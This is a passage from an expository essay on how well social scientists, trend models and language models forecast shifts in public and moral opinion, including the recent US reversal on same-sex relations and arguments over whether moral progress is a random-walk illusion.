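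A forecast can score above 1 without being worse than a random walk forecast over the same horizon. The first-round forecasts covered months 2 to 13 after the latest data, and the typical error for a random walk grows with the square root of the horizon. For a random walk without drift whose steps stayed the same size, even the best possible forecast would score about 2.7 in the first round and 2.1 in the second. If the series instead fluctuated independently around a fixed mean, a forecast of that mean would score about 0.7.

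The pandemic also raised scores, because the past changes came from a calmer period. In the first round, the teams' average score was above 2.7 for seven of the 12 series. These high scores were partly due to movements larger than the past changes would suggest, though poor forecasts may also have contributed.

### How the scientists did

The Collaborative used three statistical benchmarks: the historical mean, a random walk and a linear regression on time. It counted a series as a clear success only if the scientists' average forecast error was significantly smaller than each benchmark's. They achieved this for one of the 12 series in the first round and five in the second. The table also gives the best score any team achieved.

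| Series | Best score, first round | Best score, second round | Scientists beat all three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender–career bias | 0.52 | 0.51 | First round |
| Implicit gender–career bias | 0.53 | 0.37 | Second round |
| Positive emotion | 0.76 | 0.23 | Neither |
| Political polarization | 0.99 | 0.78 | Neither |
| Life satisfaction | 1.04 | 0.36 | Neither |
| Explicit bias against Asian Americans | 1.07 | 0.45 | Second round |
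| Implicit bias against Asian Americans | 1.13 | 0.29 | Second round |
| Support for Democrats | 1.33 | 0.59 | Neither |
| Support for Republicans | 1.61 | 2.17 | Neither |
| Negative emotion | 2.00 | 0.95 | Neither |
| Explicit bias against African Americans | 2.21 | 0.35 | Second round |
| Implicit bias against African Americans | 4.55 | 0.15 | Second round |

The best scores overstate what a forecaster could expect to achieve, because each is the lowest of at least 20 or so, and some scores would be low by luck. Only one team won the same series in both rounds. Some skill did last, though, since in 11 of the 12 series, teams that did well in the first round tended to do somewhat better than other teams in the second.

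The scientists did significantly worse than linear regression on polarization in the second round, with errors about twice as large. In the first round they were more accurate than the public on four series (life satisfaction, polarization and both measures of gender–career bias) and no more accurate on the other eight. The teams also hardly predicted the ups and downs within the year, with an average correlation between forecast and actual movements of 0.05 in the first round and 0.07 in the second.

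Even the second-round successes may partly reflect how the Collaborative built its benchmarks. Its historical-mean benchmark used a randomly drawn past value for each month, rather than the average of past values, and averaged the scores over 10,000 repetitions. Its random-walk benchmark likewise used randomly drawn past changes instead of forecasting no change. Random draws increase the error. If a series fluctuates independently around a fixed mean, a randomly chosen past value misses by about 1.4 times as much as the mean does. Adding random steps to the latest value of a random walk increases the error by the same factor.

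For most series in the first round, adding noise to the historical mean made little difference to its score. But for life satisfaction, the noise nearly doubled the score, from 1.4 to 2.7, and Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists did worse than the plain average. In the second round, the scientists succeeded on five series. For three of these, the closest benchmark's error was only about 1.35 to 1.4 times the scientists', so a plain mean or a no-change forecast might have matched them. Their advantage was larger for explicit bias against African Americans, where every benchmark's error was at least 2.2 times the scientists'.

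### What went with accuracy

Teams that used past data were more accurate than teams that relied only on theory or intuition. In the first round, only forecasts based on data were significantly better than the public's. Simpler statistical models also did better than complex ones. The winning forecast for implicit bias against Asian Americans in the first round was a single value repeated for all 12 months, and the second-round winner for life satisfaction assumed a slow return to the pre-pandemic average.

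Teams were also more accurate if a member had published research on the topic or had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament. These effects were small, each accounting for about 1 per cent or less of the variation in accuracy. More confident teams were not more accurate, and neither were teams that took the course of the pandemic into account. According to the paper's abstract, interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, but in the full statistical model the estimate for these teams is less than two standard errors from zero.

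Other work casts doubt on the finding about expertise. A later review article, *When expert predictions fail* (2024), finds no conclusive evidence that expertise in a domain improves forecasts of societal change. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from expertise. However, they relied on scientists' own descriptions of their expertise, whereas the tournament's organizers asked about publications.

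Hutcherson and colleagues set the easier task of predicting whether something would rise or fall. In spring 2020 they asked 717 psychological scientists from many countries and 394 members of the US public how American society would change. The topics included traditionalism, individualism and trust, which are closer to moral values than most of the tournament's series. On average, the scientists' predictions were no better than chance, both six months and one year ahead. That autumn, the researchers asked new groups how the same things had changed over the previous six months, and the scientists again did no better than chance. General impressions of which way society is moving are therefore too unreliable to replace measurements.

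### Which kind of process was at work

The timing of the errors is evidence against a pure random walk. If all 12 series had been random walks with steps of constant size, first-round errors should have been about 55 per cent larger in the last six months than in the first six, but they were 18 per cent smaller. The Forecasting Collaborative explains that many series shifted sharply early in the pandemic and then began to return to their earlier levels, which made forecasts close to the pre-pandemic values more accurate again.

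Five of the series stayed fairly close to a fixed level: life satisfaction, positive emotion, both measures of gender–career bias and implicit bias against Asian Americans. For these, a forecast that repeated the historical average for 12 months would have scored between 1.2 and 1.5. The same forecast would have scored 5.6 for both measures of bias against African Americans and 6.3 for support for Republicans, all three of which moved far from their past averages.

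Bias against African Americans fell well below the first-round forecasts. Teams had submitted many of those forecasts before the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and the protests that followed. The Collaborative suggests these events as a cause but calls the explanation speculative. In the second round, teams could see the new level, and the best score for implicit bias improved from 4.55 to 0.15. A sudden drop in bias followed by a stable level would produce this pattern. It would also have made the historical mean and the regression less accurate, since most of their data came from before the drop, which may explain some of the scientists' success.

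New information helped more generally. Among teams that took part in both rounds, the average score for November 2020 to April 2021 improved from 2.54 for first-round forecasts to 1.99 for second-round forecasts. But teams that revised their earlier forecasts did no better than teams that joined for the second round, so the gain apparently came from the new data rather than practice.

The Collaborative recommends that social scientists test a series for a unit root before applying a theory to it, because the historical mean is hard to beat if the series returns to a fixed level. With only 39 or 45 observations, such a test would often be inconclusive. Even tests on the much longer records of US output were inconclusive.

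### Later tests of social forecasting

Few later studies have repeated the exercise for attitudes. The University of Waterloo's *The tournament* collected forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The forecasts covered periods of 1, 2 and 20 years, but they were about public health, war, the economy and climate change. The 20-year forecasts cannot be checked until the 2040s.

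According to *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026), researchers rarely use prediction to test their mathematical models of how people influence one another's opinions. The paper argues that researchers should compare these models with a purely random model, because one model can beat another and still be too inaccurate to use.

Tests of AI forecasters are also at an early stage. *SocietyBench* (2026) uses five finished events in areas such as geopolitics and trade policy. An AI model receives the first part of an event's timeline, with names and other identifying details removed, and answers questions about what happened next, including how public opinion moved. According to the paper, hardly anyone had measured this ability before. The test covers reactions to particular events, which may have little in common with slow changes in values.

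### One year and several decades

The tournament is good evidence that social scientists could not reliably forecast these 12 series a year ahead in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence about whether moral opinion can be forecast. Emotion on Twitter and support for a party are not moral values. The bias measures are closer, but they record feelings and associations, not what people consider right. All 12 series also cover the same pandemic, so they are not 12 independent tests. The Collaborative acknowledges that social scientists might do better in normal times.

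The short horizon matters even more. Suppose the percentage of people who hold some moral opinion follows a random walk with a drift of half a point a year and yearly steps with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the drift exactly.

| | After 1 year | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the percentage has risen | 60% | 89% |
| Typical error of a no-change forecast | 2.1 points | 16 points |
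| Typical error with the drift known | 2.0 points | 10 points |

Knowing the drift reduces the error by only 3 per cent after one year, but by nearly 40 per cent after 25 years.

A forecaster with 39 months of data would have to estimate the drift, with a standard error of about 1.1 points a year, more than twice the drift itself. The no-change forecast would therefore be more accurate on average at every horizon, even though the drift is real. Extrapolation would be more accurate only with more than 16 years of data.

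## US moral opinion: decades of trend and a recent reversal

The tournament covered a single unusual year. The General Social Survey (GSS) allows a longer test because it has asked Americans many of the same moral questions since the early 1970s. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) found that opinions on such questions often keep moving in the same direction for years, so extending past trends was more accurate on average than forecasting no change. But acceptance of same-sex relations, which had risen for three decades in one of the survey's strongest trends, fell sharply between 2022 and 2024.

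### Three models of an opinion

Strimling and colleagues worked with log-odds instead of percentages. If a share y of the public holds an opinion, its log-odds are

logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

Log-odds are 0 at 50 per cent and 2.2 at 90 per cent. They have no upper or lower limit, but every value converts to a percentage between 0 and 100, so a forecast made with them can never pass 100 per cent. A constant step in log-odds also changes the percentage less when the percentage is closer to 0 or 100. A step of 0.05 takes an opinion from 50 to 51.2 per cent, but from 90 to only 90.4.

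The simplest model is a random walk without drift:

logit(y(t)) = logit(y(t−1)) + e(t)

Another model gives each opinion its own drift, c, which the forecaster estimates from its past changes:

logit(y(t)) = logit(y(t−1)) + c + e(t)

The last model has the same form but calculates the drift from the opinion's "argument advantage", A:

c = α + β·A

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed the theory behind argument advantage in 2015. Liberals and conservatives both accept moral arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority or purity mainly persuade conservatives. An opinion that is easier to defend with the widely accepted arguments should therefore gain support over time.

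To measure an opinion's argument advantage, researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. They then show a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the arguments that justify their own answer, and separately those they expect the other side to use. If 50 per cent tick an argument for "yes" and 20 per cent for "no", the difference is 0.3. The argument advantage of "yes" is the average difference over all the widely accepted arguments, and ranges from −1 to 1. The scores differ little between groups of participants, even between an opinion's supporters and its opponents.

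A single opinion's past drift is a noisy estimate, as the first section showed. Strimling and colleagues therefore found α and β by fitting a line to the past drifts and argument advantages of many opinions, which averages out much of the noise.

In 2010, 42.4 per cent of General Social Survey respondents with an opinion said that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all", according to the answer counts in the survey's *homosex* table. That share is −0.305 in log-odds. The three models give these forecasts for 2018.

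| Model | Yearly drift in log-odds | Log-odds in 2018 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | 0 | −0.305 | 42% |
| Constant drift, estimated from 1973 to 2010 | 0.048 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Argument advantage of 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.14 | 54% |

The advantage of 0.2 is assumed for illustration, while 0.01 and 0.23 are estimates of α and β from data up to 2010. The actual figure in 2018 was 57 per cent. The constant-drift forecast was too low partly because acceptance hardly changed before 1990, which lowers the average change. A drift estimated from 1990 onwards would have given 58 per cent, but a forecaster in 2010 would have needed a reason to discard the earlier years.

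### Forecasting 2018 from earlier surveys

Strimling and colleagues made such forecasts for 63 moral opinions, starting from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. The table gives the mean squared error in squared percentage points.

| Forecast of 2018 made from | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
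| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Over eight years, the typical error (the square root of these figures) was 6.7 points for the no-change forecast, 5.3 for the forecast based on past trend and 4.5 for the one based on argument advantage. Over two years, the errors were 2.9, 2.5 and 2.5 points. Opinions move little in two years, so sampling error in the surveys makes up a larger share of the forecast error.

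The no-change column also shows roughly how much of the movement was drift. Squared changes over eight years should be about 4 times as large as over two years if opinions followed random walks without drift, and 16 times as large if they moved at constant rates. The measured ratio was 5.2, though sampling error makes it lower than the true ratio. Opinions therefore seem to have drifted in consistent directions while also wandering a good deal.

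The advantage of the argument scores is less certain than it looks in the table. Most of the scores come from a study that Irina Vartanova and colleagues published in 2021, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have used them. If people come to associate an issue with fairness because opinion on it has changed, the scores may partly reflect the outcome they are used to predict. All four comparisons also have the same target year, and their confidence intervals account only for sampling error in the 2018 survey. A different set of issues or a different eight-year period could have produced a different ranking.

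### The preregistered forecast for 2021

For a stricter test, Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey was released. They stated in advance that the method would count as a success if the argument-advantage forecasts had a smaller mean squared error than the no-change forecast.

The pandemic delayed the survey due in 2020, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021, so Strimling and colleagues increased each predicted change by half to cover three years instead of two. The GSS also replaced interviews in people's homes with a postal invitation to answer online, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore reflect a change in who answered.

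The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The first row below gives the preregistered result. The last row follows from the other two.

| Opinions, 2018 to 2021 | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 46, after an exclusion decided afterwards | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| The 14 excluded | about 70 | about 67 | about 76 |

The method met its own criterion for success, since its improvement of 2.9 over the no-change forecast had a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 4.7. But the improvement was small, cutting the typical error from 5.7 to 5.4 points, and extending past trends did just as well. Argument advantage correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 per cent of the opinions and past trend for 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

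All the methods did worse over these three years than over the four years from 2014 to 2018. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the protests after George Floyd's murder and the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol by supporters of Donald Trump changed some opinions abruptly. The group of related questions with the largest errors was about free speech for people who advocate a military overthrow of the government. Both trend-based methods did worse than the no-change forecast on these questions.

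After seeing the results, Strimling and colleagues repeated the analysis without 14 opinions related to these events: free speech for militarists and for racists, the treatment of African Americans, and police violence. Argument advantage then did clearly better than past trend. But past trend had been more accurate in all four excluded groups, so leaving them out was bound to favour argument advantage. The exclusion supports the idea that events caused the large errors, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a real forecast would be, because a forecaster cannot know in advance which opinions an event will affect.

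### What could keep an opinion moving

A long trend needs a cause that persists. One candidate is an asymmetry in persuasion, and simple arithmetic shows why it would produce a constant drift in log-odds. Suppose people meet at random, a share y holds an opinion, and an opponent who meets a supporter changes sides with probability p. A supporter who meets an opponent changes sides with a smaller probability, q. Both kinds of meeting occur in proportion to y(1 − y), so the change in each period is

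change in y = (p − q)·y·(1 − y)

This formula produces the same kind of S-shaped curve seen in language change. In log-odds, the curve is almost exactly a straight line with slope p − q.

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the asymmetry directly by giving 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway people across the political spectrum, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity worked on conservatives. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the experiment can't show how often people meet each kind of argument in daily life or whether the effect lasts.

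If the mechanism is right, liberals and conservatives should both move in the liberal direction, conservatives later than liberals. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) report in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* that GSS data on 55 issues generally fit this prediction. The gap between the two groups on an issue widens while liberals change faster, then narrows as conservatives catch up.

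The other candidate is generational replacement. If people keep the views they formed when young, average opinion changes as older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood. In Gallup's (2026) May poll, 81 per cent of adults under 35 considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 55 and over. If 1.5 per cent of adults are replaced each year by newcomers who are 33 points more accepting, average acceptance rises by about half a point a year even if nobody changes their mind.

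Replacement at that rate is too slow to explain the whole trend. In the GSS, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about 1.5 points a year between 1990 and 2022. Many people must therefore have changed their minds, unless the generations were once much further apart than they are now.

*Sexual morality* (2026), by the data scientist Allen Downey, uses GSS answers from 1972 to 2024 to separate generational replacement from change within generations. It estimates one effect for each birth year and another for each survey year. For sex before marriage, replacement accounted for most of the change. More than 70 per cent of people born in 1900 considered it always or almost always wrong, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 2000s, while the effect of the survey year varied by only about 8 points. For same-sex relations, the survey year mattered much more. Opposition within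 generations rose until 1990, fell for three decades, and has risen again since 2020. The GSS mostly surveys different people each time, so these estimates show that a generation's answers changed but not which of its members changed their minds.

Generational replacement is slow and fairly predictable, because most of the adults of 2040 are already adults today. Changes of mind can reverse more easily, since they can happen faster and in either direction.

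### The reversal

The GSS and Gallup both recorded a long rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, followed by a fall. In the table, the GSS column gives the share of respondents who consider same-sex relations "not wrong at all". The Gallup columns give the share who consider them morally acceptable and the share who want the law to recognise same-sex marriages.

| Year | GSS, not wrong at all | Gallup, morally acceptable | Gallup, same-sex marriage |
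|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 28% | – | 27% |
| 2010 | 42% | 52% | 44% |
| 2018 | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| 2021 | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| 2022 | 61% | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | – | 64% | 71% |
| 2024 | 55% | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | – | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | – | 62% | 65% |

Extending Gallup's trend from 2001 to 2022 in log-odds would have given a forecast of 76 per cent moral acceptance for 2026, which is 14 points too high. The no-change forecast would have been 9 points too high.

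Republicans account for most of the fall. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Republicans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable has dropped by 21 points since 2022, to 35 per cent. Among independents it fell by 8 points, to 64 per cent, and among Democrats it hardly changed. This is a problem for the persuasion theory, which predicts that conservatives will follow liberals with a delay rather than turn back.

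The change extends beyond same-sex relations. Good Authority's *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative* reports a significant rise in support for traditional gender roles between about 2021 and 2024, again mainly among Republicans. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of 5 of 20 behaviours fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. The five include gambling, birth control and cloning animals, which have little in common, so part of the drop may come from an unusual sample. In the GSS, however, support for a right to abortion for any reason rose from 56 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2024.

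### Downey's bet on a rebound

When Gallup's figure fell from 71 to 64 per cent in 2023, Downey argued in *Backlash of Homophobia* (2023) that a lasting reversal was unlikely. Year-to-year changes of 4 points were not unusual, the new figure was not far below the long-term trend, and some decline was to be expected after 2022's record high. He added that generational replacement could hardly reverse, and that people's growing concern for those outside their own group had seldom reversed and never for long.

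He estimated that 1 of the 7 points was a return to the trend, 4 or 5 were within the usual random variation, and only 1 or 2 might be a real change. He said he would bet the next figure would be at least 3 points higher.

The figure was 64 per cent again in 2024 and 2025, then 62 per cent in the survey after that. Downey reasoned as if opinion followed a stable trend. If most of the fall had been temporary, opinion should have recovered most of it by the first survey after it. The three later surveys fit a random walk better than a stable trend.

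His argument about replacement was correct, but it did not rule out a fall. At half a point a year, replacement would have added about 2 points to acceptance between 2022 and 2026. Acceptance instead fell by 9 points, so changes of mind must have lowered it by about 11.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also forecast survey answers, since their training data contain much of what people have written about past opinion. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, forecast that 69 per cent of Americans would answer "not wrong at all" in the 2024 GSS, with a 90 per cent range of 66 to 72. The actual figure was 54.7 per cent. This result could not have been in the training data, because interviews began in April 2024 and the survey's organisers released the data the following year, according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025).

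GPT-4o's point forecast was a reasonable extension of the trend. A random walk with drift in log-odds, fitted to the GSS from 1990 to 2021, gives 67 per cent for 2024. The larger fault was the narrow range. The random walk's 95 per cent interval is about 60 to 74 per cent, more than twice as wide as GPT-4o's range. The actual figure would still have fallen outside this interval, but by 5 points instead of 11. GPT-4o also forecast 73 per cent support for legal cannabis, with a range of 70 to 76, and the result was 68.5.

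An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, forecast 16 GSS items for 2024 from their values in 2010. Its average error was 6.4 points, against 9.2 for the no-change forecast, and it got the direction right for 14 of the 16. These results may overstate its forecasting ability, because its training data ran to September 2021 and it may already have learned what happened in the first 11 of the 14 years.

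GPT-4o's forecasts are also too confident about the distant future. It forecasts that 66 per cent will answer "not wrong at all" in 2030, 75 per cent in 2050 and 80 per cent in 2100. Its 80 per cent ranges, widened to allow for its past overconfidence, are 18, 22 and 22 points wide, which implies that the forecast for 2100 is as precise as the one for 2050. A random walk with steps as large as those since 1990 would give ranges about 13, 23 and 34 points wide around the same forecasts, even if the drift were known exactly.

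### Noise, a new method, a break or a random walk

Sampling error cannot explain the whole 6.5-point fall in the GSS. In the 2022 survey, 2,249 people chose one of the four answers about same-sex relations. If the 2024 sample was about as large, the difference between the two surveys has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or somewhat more allowing for the survey's design. Gallup's margins of error are wider, because it asks only about 750 people whether same-sex relations are acceptable. Its drop in 2023 was only slightly too large to be chance, but all four figures since then lie between 62 and 64 per cent.

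Larger surveys also show a recent decline in support for same-sex marriage. *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), draws on interviews with more than 22,000 adults in 2025. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports PRRI's latest figure for support as 65 per cent, down from 69 per cent in 2022. The article also cites a July 2026 YouGov poll that found only 54 per cent support, but YouGov recorded 13 per cent as "not sure", compared with 3 per cent in Gallup's poll. Comparing figures from different pollsters is therefore a poor way to measure change.

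The GSS's switch to online answers may have exaggerated the fall in acceptance. People may be more or less willing to admit disapproval online than to an interviewer, and the few who responded in 2021 may have been unusually accepting. Acceptance in 2024 was only 2 points lower than in 2018, the last survey before the switch. Downey's measure of opposition, the share who answer "always" or "almost always" wrong, also rose only a little after 2020, though it leaves out people who moved from "not wrong at all" to "wrong only sometimes". But Gallup interviews by telephone, so the GSS's switch cannot explain the decline Gallup found.

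Trends in data from Project Implicit, the website that supplied the tournament's bias measures, held for years before at least one reversed. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) found that attitudes from 2017 to 2020 largely followed forecasts based on the previous decade. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, then compared forecasts for 2021 to 2024 with 2.5 million new tests. Implicit bias against gay people was forecast to fall from 0.10 to 0.06 on the test's scale, where 0 is neutral, but it rose from 0.11 to 0.12. Even so, the forecast's 95 per cent interval was wide enough to contain 96 per cent of the monthly averages.

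Charlesworth and colleagues report that openly stated bias against gay people rose by 10 per cent, but from a level so close to neutral that the rise was only about 0.01 on a seven-point scale. The average also doesn't show that conservatives and liberals grew further apart. Conservatives' stated bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved slightly further in the opposite direction. Implicit bias rose more among young respondents (from 0.02 to 0.07) than among older ones (from 0.26 to 0.27). Generational replacement still favours acceptance as long as the young are less biased than the old, but its effect weakens as the gap narrows.

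Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights*, see the change as a recalibration of support rather than a collapse. They point out that the share of Americans who think the country should do more for gay rights fell from 50 per cent in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025, as we would expect if people believed that gay people had gained influence. That belief could explain weaker support for new measures, but it is a weaker explanation for why fewer people consider same-sex relations morally acceptable.

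A structural break is plausible, partly because the long rise began with one. In every GSS from 1973 to 1990, between 11 and 16 per cent answered "not wrong at all". Extending the average change over those years would have given a forecast of about 16 per cent for 2022, 45 percentage points below the actual figure.

Between 1990 and 2022, the average yearly step in log-odds was 0.074, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. This drift is more than four standard errors from zero, so a random walk without drift describes those years poorly. A walk that kept this drift would have reached 65 per cent in 2024, with a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 71. The actual figure was three standard errors below that forecast, which is unlikely unless the process behind the steps changed or the GSS's method distorted the figures. This calculation assumes that the steps follow a normal distribution and that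 nobody picked this question because it had reversed.

Dating a break in the trend is difficult. An exploratory search by Charlesworth and colleagues put the turning point for most implicit attitudes in mid-2020, but Gallup's figure for moral acceptance kept rising until 2022. It is also unclear whether a break would be a single drop or a new downward drift. *America's moral inflection point* quotes Frank Newport of Gallup as saying that the shift in moral views may be temporary or more substantial.

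If acceptance now has a drift of −0.05 a year, the first section's formula implies that we would need about 14 years of data for the estimated drift to be two standard errors from zero. The forecasts diverge well before then. Starting from 55 per cent in 2024, acceptance would reach 72 per cent by 2034 if the old drift resumed, stay at 55 per cent with no drift, and fall to 42 per cent with a drift of −0.05.

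## Moral history: progress, or wandering that looks like progress

Half a century of American surveys is too short to show whether values have a direction over centuries. The longer record seems to show one. Many societies once accepted slavery, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from politics, and far fewer do now. But a random walk could also leave the impression that values have been improving and will go on improving, because we judge the past by the values we happen to have reached.

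### Why a random walk looks like progress

*Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents this argument through two characters. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that if we measure progress only by comparison with our present values, even a random walk will look like progress towards us.

Suppose a society's moral outlook consists of n values, each of which follows its own random walk with steps of standard deviation s. Over k steps, the change in one value has variance s²·k. The squared distance between two outlooks is the sum of the squared differences in each value, so the expected squared distance between the present outlook and the outlook k steps ago is

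n·s²·k

The typical distance is the square root of this. The table uses 26 values and steps of 0.05, first without drift and then with a drift of 0.0125 per step in every value.

| Steps from the present | −16 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, no drift | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Distance, with drift | 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.44 |

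Someone at step 0 looking back along the walk without drift sees a society that kept getting closer to what they consider the right values. Progress seems to speed up, since the last 4 steps close as much of the gap as the 12 before them. The apparent progress ends at the present, and every later society is further away again. Yudkowsky jokes about someone who sees past societies differ less and less from the present, extends the trend, and concludes that the future will be "even less different from the present than the present".

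The illusion of steady progress gets stronger as we consider more values. With a single value, there is a 27 per cent chance that the society was closer to its present position 16 steps ago than 4 steps ago, which would spoil the illusion. With 26 values, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later illustrated the argument with Nico Mace's graph of simulated random walks in many dimensions. It shows how far each walk is from the point it reaches at step 10,000. Every walk eventually approaches that point, because the point is defined as wherever the walk ended up. Kokotajlo argues that values would appear to progress even if they changed at random, though he does not think they actually change that way.

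The argument therefore removes one piece of evidence for progress, but it does not show that values wander. As the table shows, a walk with drift approaches the present in a similar way, but its distance from the present grows faster as we look further back. Between 4 and 16 steps back, the distance doubles without drift and increases by a factor of 2.5 with it. The variance ratio uses the same fact. Even clear drift would not show that values had improved, because a society can move steadily in a bad direction.

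The result also depends on whose values we use to judge the change. A random walk tends to move away from any standard fixed in advance. If values had followed such a walk since Roman times, a Roman who could watch the next two thousand years would see mostly decline.

### Defending particular changes

One reply is to defend particular changes without ranking whole eras. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, takes the growing acceptance of homosexuality as an example. He doesn't believe morality is objective, but thinks most readers will see this change as a real improvement. He uses "moral progress" to mean changes that a person endorses for a good reason, such as better knowledge or reasoning, and not whatever changes happen to occur.

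In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Karnofsky added that he had never claimed today's society was morally better overall. This avoids the hindsight argument, which concerns the total distance between outlooks. But we can endorse a change without knowing what caused it, and a forecaster needs to know the cause to judge whether similar changes will follow.

Kokotajlo worries that an unreliable process can produce good changes for a while. He imagines that moral ideas spread because they sound good, help solve practical problems, make people happier, or lead people to have more children. Suppose that growing wealth has made sounding good more important. The ideas that spread for this reason may so far have been mostly good, and acceptance of homosexuality may be one of them. But the same process could later favour ideas that sound good and do harm. Kokotajlo would therefore defer to future values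 only if he trusted the process that produced them. This condition also matters for proposals to have AI extrapolate human values.

### Changes that go only one way

Yudkowsky challenges believers in progress to show that value change has a direction and to explain what produces that direction. He warns against defining progress as, say, more democracy. At some point nobody valued democracy, and this definition doesn't explain how people came to value it.

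Readers of his essay suggested several tests. One reader proposed counting how often moral judgements had flipped between "right" and "wrong", assuming that a random walk would flip more often than a process with a direction. The test is weak because random walks stay on one side of neutral for long periods. A walk of 100 steps that starts at neutral crosses it only about six times on average, compared with about 50 times for independent fluctuations around neutral. Another reader pointed out that people may avoid going back to a position they have rejected, in which case values would seldom flip even if they had no overall direction.

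Other readers looked for reasons and experiences that change minds in only one direction. Suppose people already believe that anyone with an intelligence and emotional life like their own deserves equal treatment, and then learn that a group they had excluded meets this condition. They keep the principle but apply it to more people, and they are unlikely to forget what they learned. Two of the suggested tests use this asymmetry. Researchers could bring two societies with different moral codes into contact and count the converts each way, or call a change progress if people on both sides favour it after hearing the arguments.

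This kind of asymmetry would produce drift, as in the previous section's persuasion model. Whether the drift is an improvement depends on why people convert. Learning new facts is a good reason to convert, but effective propaganda also wins over more people than it loses.

The best-known description of the direction of moral change is an expanding circle of moral concern, which has grown from family and tribe to include other races, women and, increasingly, animals. But almost any path through a large space of values fits some flattering description. Suppose a historian can choose from 100 unrelated descriptions, such as "more freedom" or "more loyalty", and apply each in either direction. With 26 values, the best-fitting description will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with a random path.

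The description of moral history as an expanding circle may have been chosen because it fits the record. One reader mentions the objection that the circle has lost gods and the dead, and another replies that these do not exist, so losing them does not make the circle smaller. The reply is reasonable, but it adjusts the description after the fact to fit the record. A fairer test would fix the description first and then apply it to societies or periods that nobody had used in choosing it.

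### Why so many people report decline

Most people report moral decline, though we might expect them to report progress if they always judged the past by present values. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters put to more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. The figure was 86 per cent for 58 questions asked in 59 other countries.

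This is evidence against the idea that people automatically see their own time as the peak of morality. It is much weaker evidence against the hindsight argument, because the questions were mainly about everyday behaviour, such as kindness and honesty, and someone can think present standards are right but that other people fail to meet them. Answers about the treatment of particular groups fit the hindsight argument better. In those polls, 59 per cent of Americans said treatment of African Americans had improved, 51 per cent said the same about people with physical disabilities, and 50 per cent about gay people.

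The reported decline in everyday morality is probably an illusion. Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, which pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. The answers, from about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020, showed no decline. This doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same, because people's standards may have risen or fallen.

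Contact with the past can weaken the illusion of moral decline. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to an AI model and predict its moral judgements. Some used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the others used a current one. The older model reduced belief in moral decline more than the current one did. This fits the hindsight argument, since readers who meet the moral views of 1930 judge them by the standards of 2026. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

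### Schwitzgebel's test

A better test would compare many societies over a long time without judging them by how closely their values match today's. Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines such a test in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* He imagines scoring each society from −1 to +1 on 26 values, one for each letter of the alphabet. A society that highly values racial equality might score +0.8 on that value, while one that thinks people should favour their own race might score −0.3.

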